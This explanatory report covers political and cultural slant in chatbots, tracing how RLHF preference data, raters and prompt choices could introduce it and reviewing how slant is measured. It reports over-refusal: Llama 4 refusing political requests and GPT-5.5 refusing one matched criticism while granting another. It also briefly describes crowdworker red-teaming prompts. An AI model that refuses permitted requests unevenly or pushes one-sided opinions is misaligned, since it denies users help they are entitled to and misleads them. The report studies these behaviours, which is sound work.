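# Political and cultural bias in the human preference data used to train chatbots: the choice of raters and prompts

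## How preference data are made and where a slant could enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models in several stages. In one stage, people compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the company then trains the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare the answers are raters, and the question or request is the prompt. Each piece of preference data records a prompt, the candidate answers and the rater's choice.

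Many chatbots have a slant, meaning that their answers consistently favour one political, moral or cultural side on some stated measure. Raters are an obvious possible source because they supply opinions, but they come late in a long process. The company running that process makes most of the decisions, including who the raters are and what they see.

### One record, from start to finish

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of a prompt that calls for a judgement. Asking for the current immigration rate would call only for a fact. Suppose a rater sees the first prompt with two answers. Answer A argues for keeping immigration open and cites labour shortages, while answer B argues for a halt and cites the cost of housing. The rater picks A. The answers and the choice are invented, but real records have this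 form.

Training starts long before such a record exists. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Given the immigration question, it might produce a newspaper column, a forum quarrel or the next item of a survey, depending on what usually followed such questions in its training data.

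In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gathers prompts with example answers and trains the base model to imitate the answers, which turns it into something like an assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this stage. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes about 13,000 training prompts for supervised fine-tuning, with example answers from hired contractors.

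The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to a prompt, and a rater compares them. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Other projects ask raters to grade a pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that even the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work was reduced to a win or loss before training. So the immigration record holds the prompt, the two answers and the fact that A won, but not the reason. The rater may have chosen A because they favour immigration, or just because it was clearer and better organised.

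### From choices to a reward

Raters cannot score every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. They usually take the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a single number (the reward) for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between rewards and choices is a formula that goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

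$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward for answer A, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater chooses A over B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If A's reward is 1.2 and B's is 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 69%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference.

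Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For the immigration record, this means reducing $-\log \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, which raises A's reward relative to B's. If many raters judge this pair and 69% choose A, the best-fitting reward gap is again about 0.8. The formula has no term for the rater, so two sharply opposed groups of unequal size produce the same reward gap as a mild preference shared by everyone.

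### From a reward to a chatbot

In preference optimisation the chatbot itself changes. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard goal, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

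The symbol $\pi$ stands for the chatbot in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, so the first term is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model, even where moving further would increase its reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training text, and because without the penalty a chatbot can end up giving the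 same high-scoring answer repeatedly.

The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form, which follows from a result that Rafailov and colleagues set out. For the two immigration answers it comes to:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible chatbot by the lights of the objective. The first factor on the right is the starting model's own leaning, which pretraining and the example answers produced. The second carries the raters' choices. If both answers earn the same reward, the second factor equals 1 and the chatbot keeps whatever leaning it already had. If the rewards differ, a small $\beta$ can make a modest majority among raters count for a great deal. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the two factors are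 a fair sketch of what the dispute over slant is about.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same relation to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on each record, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model. It gives most weight to records that the chatbot currently gets wrong. A rater's vote for A pushes the chatbot in the same direction as it would through a reward model.

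A reward model can also apply raters' preferences to questions that no rater has seen. InstructGPT's final training stage used 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. A rater's choice between answers about stopping immigration could therefore affect a chatbot's answer about asylum rules.

### Current practice

Developers usually run through the sequence more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which preference data, reward models and safety policies all keep changing. Many developers also add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, which include mathematics but not political questions such as whether a country should stop immigration.

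The rater is often an AI model. Lambert estimates that one comparison by a person costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one by an AI rater costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", a model decides which of two answers better fits a written principle. Some pairs involve no comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a fully open model whose developers build much of their preference data synthetically. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the chosen answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected answer.

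People are still involved in the process, though. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models, and that some were fired for using AI to do the work. Outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgements the leading companies use.

### Where a slant could enter

A slant could enter at seven points: the pretraining text, the example answers, the prompts, the candidate answers, the raters, the guidelines given to raters, and the corrections a company makes afterwards.

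If the pretraining text argues more often or more fluently for one side of the immigration question, the base model will tend to assign that side's sentences higher probability. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that developers build reward models from language models, so a slant from pretraining could also be present in the reward model, which is supposed to represent the raters. An AI rater's judgments are likewise shaped by its own pretraining.

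A slant can enter the example answers through whoever writes them. At OpenAI in 2022, the same team of contractors wrote the example answers and later ranked the candidate answers, so their views could influence the model at both steps. Today, another company's chatbot often writes the examples. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 model on about a million examples, most of them synthetic, from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Tülu 3 could therefore have picked up any leaning those models had on immigration.

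The choice of prompts determines which subjects raters judge. If nobody asks about immigration, raters never express a view on it, and if most of the questions come from one camp, they are likely to reflect that camp's framing. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, with a limit of 200 per user, and had contractors write others. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. Users are still a source of prompts. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

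Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. As Lambert stresses, the winner only has to be better than the alternative, and it may not be right or even good. If answers A and B had both defended open immigration, the vote might have taught the model something about tone or length but almost nothing about immigration. Developers also prefer candidate answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, so a slant from an earlier stage can narrow the choice before raters see the answers.

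The choice of raters could also introduce a slant. OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It used a test to screen them for, among other things, sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflected "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not human values at large.

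Raters work from detailed written instructions agreed between the company that buys the data and the company that supplies it. InstructGPT's raters had to flag whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. In early 2023, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* published part of the company's guidelines on political and controversial topics, which told reviewers not to take political sides. It also described weekly meetings to settle reviewers' questions. OpenAI later introduced its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidance for the people doing RLHF. Lambert leaves open whether paid raters follow such instructions or their own values, and a recorded preference doesn't show which they did.

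The company also has final control over the data. Preference data tend to arrive in weekly batches, and developers discard some of the data, revise the instructions and train again. A company that thought its chatbot favored answer A too much could write new example answers or commission comparisons that reward a neutral reply. This might remove a slant, overcorrect it, or introduce a new one.

### The competing explanations

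There are three possible explanations for a chatbot's political slant. The first, which is this report's subject, is that the slant comes from the preference data, either because the raters lean one way or because the prompts and candidate answers let their leanings affect the ratings on some subjects and not on others. The second is that the model had already picked up the slant from pretraining text or example answers before the raters began. The third is that a company deliberately makes a training decision because of the political direction it will give the model, whether through rules for raters or in some other way.

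Researchers often separate pretraining from everything after it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) says the field generally assumes that biased pretraining text makes biased models, and presents post-training as the alternative source. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines how closely the political stances in the training data match those of the finished model. Separating the stages is useful, but it doesn't isolate the raters' influence. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, so a slant that appears after pretraining may come from the example answers used in fine-tuning rather than from the raters.

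More than one explanation for a slant can be true of the same chatbot, because the company also chooses its raters and prompts. If a company recruits raters in one country because wages there are low, and they happen to favour answer A, the slant enters through the raters as a by-product of saving money. If it recruited the same people because they favour answer A, the slant would still enter through them, but deliberately. The preference data could be identical in both cases.

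## What slant chatbots show and how it is measured

Explaining chatbots' political slant requires measuring it accurately, which is harder than headlines suggest. Researchers have mainly used four methods: they give chatbots political questionnaires, grade their free answers to policy questions, compare their answers to matched requests from opposite sides, or ask members of the public which answers seem slanted. Most of these studies find that chatbots lean left by American standards, but the results vary much more on how far they lean and which company's models lean furthest.

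### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The easiest method is to give a chatbot a quiz written for people. Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, a website from 2001. Respondents rate 62 statements, such as that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, by picking one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An unpublished formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Chatbots usually score as economically left-wing and libertarian.

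However, the scores depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models changed their answers when the researchers made them choose an option, and changed them again when the researchers rephrased the prompt or let the models answer freely. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and ran nearly 2,700 tests with ten versions of the instructions. The settings that control randomness in a model's output made little difference to the scores. The wording of the instructions and the fine-tuning both mattered a good deal, but fine-tuning on non-political text shifted the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. This makes it harder to trace a slant to its source, because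 a model's score can change after training that taught it nothing about politics.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details to average out the noise. Most of the models still leaned libertarian-left on average, so the lean did not come from a single prompt. However, the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores.

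They also worked out the hidden formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so each counts for a lot. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves that score by 1.11 points on average, against 0.47 for the 43 statements behind the social score. (One statement affects neither.)

Their most useful point is that a model that picks answers at random, or always takes the first option, ends up near (0, 0), the centre of the compass, once the researcher averages over different orderings of the options. The model looks moderate even though it has expressed no view.

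In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) gave three questionnaires to chatbots and base models. The chatbots scored left of centre and the base models close to the centre. On Rozado's three other measures, though, the base models leaned slightly left. Rozado suspects that base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, which would pull their scores towards the middle. If so, questionnaires exaggerate how much of a chatbot's slant appears after pretraining.

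### Free answers and the public's ratings

Rozado's other measures used text that the models wrote freely. The first compared the models' phrases with those of members of Congress. Democrats more often say "gun violence" and "minimum wage", for instance, while Republicans more often say "illegal immigrants" and "balanced budgets". The second used an AI model to classify policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the third used it to score the tone of comments on 290 public figures. On all three measures, the chatbots leaned left much more than the base models did. Rozado acknowledges that the phrase comparison has a weakness, because terms that Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may simply be more common in everyday English.

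Each of these methods needs a researcher or a model to decide what counts as left-leaning. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to decide instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

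On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. One of Alibaba's models generated an argument for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that it gives people no second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder slant in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, since Republicans might have rated answers as left-leaning just because they disagreed with them.

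Public perception is an imperfect guide because, as Hall concedes, an answer can seem neutral but be factually wrong, or seem slanted but be correct. The slant was fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put Westwood's questions to newer models, as described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). The newspaper told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. A reporter then marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an AI model sort those answers. The AI's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

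OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left's in the remaining 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but 40% of its answers were wholly left-leaning. The wholly left-leaning share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Even for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", the share was 50%.

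OpenAI said it could not replicate these results, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products.

The thirty-word limit is the clearest problem because it leaves little room for a second side. Westwood's study had used the same instructions but asked for longer answers. One critic reran the Post's test and got similar figures. When the critic removed the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of wholly left-leaning answers fell to 62%, and without any of the writing instructions it fell to 34%. For Claude, the shares were 17% and 9%.

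Some of the questions were also poor tests of a partisan divide. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour. A plain "no" counted as left-leaning, although plenty of Republicans would say the same. The critic then kept only the questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. The share of wholly left-leaning answers on those questions dropped to 16% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude.

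But the Post's scoring can also hide a slant, because it would count a model as balanced even if the model set out both sides and then sided with the left every time. When the critic had AI models regrade the same answers for any sign of preference, they rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning left to some degree, compared with 30% of Claude's. So the 80% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left under a fairer test.

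### Paired requests and the companies' own tests

A chatbot's answer can look reasonable until it is compared with its answer to the same request about a matched subject. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, using pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.

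An AI judge scored each pair for differences in tone and framing. A score of 100% would mean that the judge found no bias in any pair. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 only 25%. Gemini's large lead in the Post test almost disappears here, which suggests that a model can present both sides without treating them alike. The score does not measure which side received better treatment.

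Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a similar test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The grader also found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, at 46%, and that Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

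Claude has since improved on this test. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

The comparison between companies warrants caution. Anthropic tested its 2025 models with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) that told Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The choice of grader also mattered, at least for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A chatbot can also write equally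 good essays for either party on request and still favour one of them when a user asks an open question, so Grok 4's 96% is compatible with the Post's results for its successor.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) separates five forms, or axes, of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the slant of the user's question;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
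- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the most charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the most charged conservative one includes "our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, mostly in the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. That would be consistent with models going along more readily with liberal framing, but the overall score does not record the direction of the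 bias.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including the many unrelated to politics, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's political answers are slanted.

### When the chatbot knows who is asking

Most of these tests use a model with no record of the user, but ChatGPT can draw on a person's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that a Princeton group ran in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. The group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user asked their own account the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring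 the Republican side).

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, a small effect in preliminary results. Some individual answers changed more. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, and one that recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. But the judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers differed mainly in what they emphasised.

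Memory therefore adds a slant that varies from user to user and does not come from the raters. Tests without memory come closer to measuring the slant that comes from training.

### What would count as neutral

All of these scores depend on some idea of what an unslanted answer would look like. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers several such ideas and rejects the obvious ones. Training a chatbot never to change anyone's mind would lead it to argue against good reasons, or hide them, to keep users' opinions where they were. Accuracy is not enough either, because a selection of true facts can mislead.

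Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. The best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. With two sides, if $a_1(y)$ and $a_2(y)$ are the shares of each that approve of answer $y$, the rule is:

$$\max_y\; a_1(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1(y) = a_2(y)$$

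Suppose 90% of people who want more immigration and 40% of people who want less approve of one answer about it, while 65% of each group approve of another. The rule selects the second answer, although both have the same average approval. To approve, people only have to feel that the answer represents their side fairly, which a survey can establish. They don't have to agree with its conclusion, and it doesn't need to have one.

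This method works best where people accept the same facts but weigh them differently, as Hall thinks they often do on the death penalty. It is less convincing where they disagree about the facts. If one side holds a false belief about a vaccine's safety, an answer that satisfies both sides may have to treat that belief as respectable. The Decoder makes this objection to the Post test, arguing that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. A model that reports the evidence on such a question would score as left-leaning even if its training had no political content. Stray accepts that the method won't always give an ideal result, but defends it as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

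Measuring slant also requires choosing which sides to compare. Most of the tests use today's Democrats and Republicans, so an answer in favour of public health insurance counts as leaning left, though many conservatives in other countries would accept it. Schaul reports that many scholars doubt neutrality is possible, because a middle position is itself a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

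### The pattern to explain

The firmest finding is the direction of the slant, which is liberal. It appears in questionnaires, free text, the public's ratings and role-play. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 invented dilemmas, such as a friend's appeal to support a "sanctuary city", with growing pressure to take a stand. AI judges scored the answers from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so widely between scenarios that this is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same judges gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so the real lean is probably smaller than the raw scores.

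Most of this evidence concerns American politics, with some exceptions. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that a Danish team tested leading chatbots in February and March 2026, judged them biased, and recommended against using them for political advice.

The models also resemble one another. In the role-play test they scored high on egalitarianism (17 out of 20 on average) and low on deference to authority (6), and differed little from company to company on most values. The seven that leaned left included DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both from China. A shared source would explain these similarities more easily than the opinions of one company's staff or one pool of raters. The companies train on much of the same web text, and according to The Decoder, Grok probably learned from the same data as its rivals or from their output.

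There are exceptions, but the measures don't agree on what they are. The table compares three companies, using different generations of their models.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on four combined measures, January 2025 (1 = least biased of 20) | 17 (GPT-4o) | 19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 2 (Grok Beta) |
| Public's ratings, May 2025 | most slanted | least slanted | second most slanted |
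| Even-handedness on paired prompts, November 2025 (higher is better) | 89% (GPT-5) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Consistent tone on paired subjects, May 2026 (higher is better) | 38% (GPT-5.5) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 25% (Grok 4.3) |
| Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 (lower is better) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

Updates to the models may explain some of the disagreement, but not in the last two rows, which test the same versions. Gemini does tend to give both sides, but this may reflect a rule about format, with much the same leanings underneath. Grok is the most erratic, and xAI has repeatedly changed it. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which used political quizzes to test seven chatbots, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. *Political Alignment in Large Language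 Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with downloadable weights.

The slant also varies by subject. Westwood's participants saw a near-universal left slant on only 18 of 30 questions, and reward models also lean more on some topics than on others. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. Grok gave wholly left-leaning answers on many subjects but a wholly right-leaning one on transgender rights, where it matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone at xAI intervened on that topic. A uniform push to the left would not produce differences like these.

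## Which prompts and answers raters are shown

A chatbot that leans strongly on some subjects and hardly at all on others may owe the difference to what its raters saw, whatever they themselves believed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference record into three steps. With $y$ for the rater's choice, they write the probability of a record as:

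$$\Pr(x, A, B, y) = \Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(A, B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(y \mid A, B, x)$$

The rater's judgement affects only the last term. The prompt and the answers determine which judgements the rater makes, so a company could recruit a perfectly balanced panel and still collect lopsided data.

### Where the prompts come from

Developers mainly get prompts by asking raters to write them, taking them from users' conversations, paying people to write ones that provoke harmful answers, or having a model generate them.

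When raters write the prompts, the topics depend heavily on the instructions. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and score the answers. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something on which people in their community disagree. When free to choose any topic, people discussed subjects such as recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked about values, they raised relationships, job searches and religion, and when asked about controversy, they raised abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Of the 22 topics identified, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation. The news probably also influenced the topics, since the conversations took place between 22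 November and 22 December 2023, soon after the war in Gaza began.

Prompt topics also varied with who wrote them. Kirk and colleagues tested each topic against the writers' gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, holding the instructions constant. About 11% of the links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But these were only tendencies, since 84% of small clusters of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would have been.

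The topics affected how raters ranked the models. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in the controversial conversations but not in the free ones, and the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. A developer choosing between the two could have reached opposite conclusions from the same raters, depending on what it had asked them to talk about.

User logs show what people ask when nobody instructs them, and most of it has nothing to do with politics. *IssueBench* (2025) gathered 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of real conversations. It kept the English ones and removed those with no plausible connection to political issues or writing help, such as any that mentioned "python", which left 23%. The political share must be smaller still, because the filter removed only the obvious cases.

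These logs don't reveal the true share of conversations that are political, though. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), WildChat recorded people who used free public chatbots, LMSYS-Chat recorded visitors to a demonstration site and a model-comparison site in mid-2023, and ShareChat holds only conversations that users chose to share by link. The study compares political talk across such sources but deliberately gives no estimate of how often AI users in general discuss politics. A company's own logs avoid some of these problems but still contain only its own customers' questions.

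Prompts written to provoke cover a very different mix of topics. In 2022 Anthropic paid crowdworkers to "red-team" its models, or try to make them misbehave. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 38,961 attempts in the resulting dataset. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reviewers labelled a few per cent of the attempts by type of harm. The most common label was discrimination and injustice, followed by hate speech and offensive language. Some workers reused a template that asked for a term, starting with a given letter, that insults some group. The template was quick to fill in, and workers earned more by finishing more tasks. So the number of prompts about insults in such a dataset partly reflects how easy they are to write.

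Model-written prompts are the cheapest and seem to be the least controversial. For Alpaca, a Stanford project, an OpenAI model wrote 52,000 instructions, starting from 175 examples written by people. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted a version of this dataset and two others into seven categories of human values. They labelled 6,501 records by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier agreed with human checkers 84% of the time. In Alpaca, 93% of the records fell into the two categories for seeking knowledge and information, and 0.17% fell into justice and rights.

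The same category reached 1.8% in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset in which Anthropic's raters judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the hand-labelled sample, all of it from HH-RLHF, 3.1% of the records fell under justice and rights and 7.6% under civility and tolerance, which includes requests for racial slurs and antisemitic remarks. The sample suggests that raters saw more conversations about abuse than about rights, though neither category is the same as politics.

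Obi and colleagues' audit of the values in the data is better read as a count of topics. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers are spread almost identically across the categories. Knowledge accounts for 33.8% of chosen answers and 33.7% of rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.76% of each. The category evidently depends on the subject of the conversation, which both answers share, so it reveals little about which answer raters preferred.

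### How balanced raters could produce a slanted reward model

Preference data don't include raters' reasons, so a reward model can be wrong about why an answer won. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student liked the small classes and did not care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. A reward model can therefore attribute a choice to something much broader than the rater had in mind.

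An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of prompts could matter. Suppose the raters are evenly split on politics. The developer collects 200 pairs of answers to prompts about insults to social groups, such as a request for a cruel joke about immigrants. In 90% of these pairs, the raters choose the answer that defends the group. The developer also collects 20 pairs on political questions, such as whether to stop immigration, where one answer favours the disadvantaged group and the other does not. The raters choose each kind of answer in 10 of these pairs.

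Now suppose that the reward model can see only one thing about an answer, namely whether it expresses sympathy for a disadvantaged group. The sympathetic answer in each pair gets a reward of $w$ and the other gets zero, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the sympathetic one is $\sigma(w)$. Training has to find a single $w$ for all 220 pairs. The sympathetic answer won 180 times on insults and 10 times on politics, which makes 190 wins and 30 losses:

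$$w = \ln\frac{190}{30} \approx 1.85, \qquad \sigma(1.85) \approx 0.86$$

On political questions, the reward model now predicts that 86% of raters would choose the sympathetic answer, but the true figure is 50%. Preference optimisation would then push the chatbot towards the sympathetic side of the immigration debate, even though the raters were evenly split.

With 200 political pairs, split 100 to 100, there are 280 wins and 120 losses. The weight falls to $\ln(280/120) \approx 0.85$ and the prediction to 70%, which is closer to the even split but still wrong. With 2,000 political pairs the weight would drop to about 0.15, but then the reward model would score defending a group barely higher than insulting it. The model can't predict both subjects correctly as long as it relies on the same single feature for both.

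The tilt is to the left entirely because of the subjects chosen. If the developer had collected 200 pairs about insults to soldiers, police officers and churchgoers, and the reward model's one feature had been respect for traditional institutions, the same arithmetic would have produced a tilt to the right.

The example's weakness is that its reward model has only one feature. With a second feature that is active only on political questions, the model could fit both sets of choices exactly, by learning a weight of about 2.2 for insults and cancelling it for politics. Real reward models have thousands of internal dimensions and could in principle draw this distinction. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 dimensions with plain-language names captured only 6% of the variation among chatbot answers, so using one dimension is a drastic simplification. A few political pairs may provide too little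 training signal for a reward model to separate the two subjects, but experiments are needed to find out whether real reward models separate them.

### What happened with real reward models

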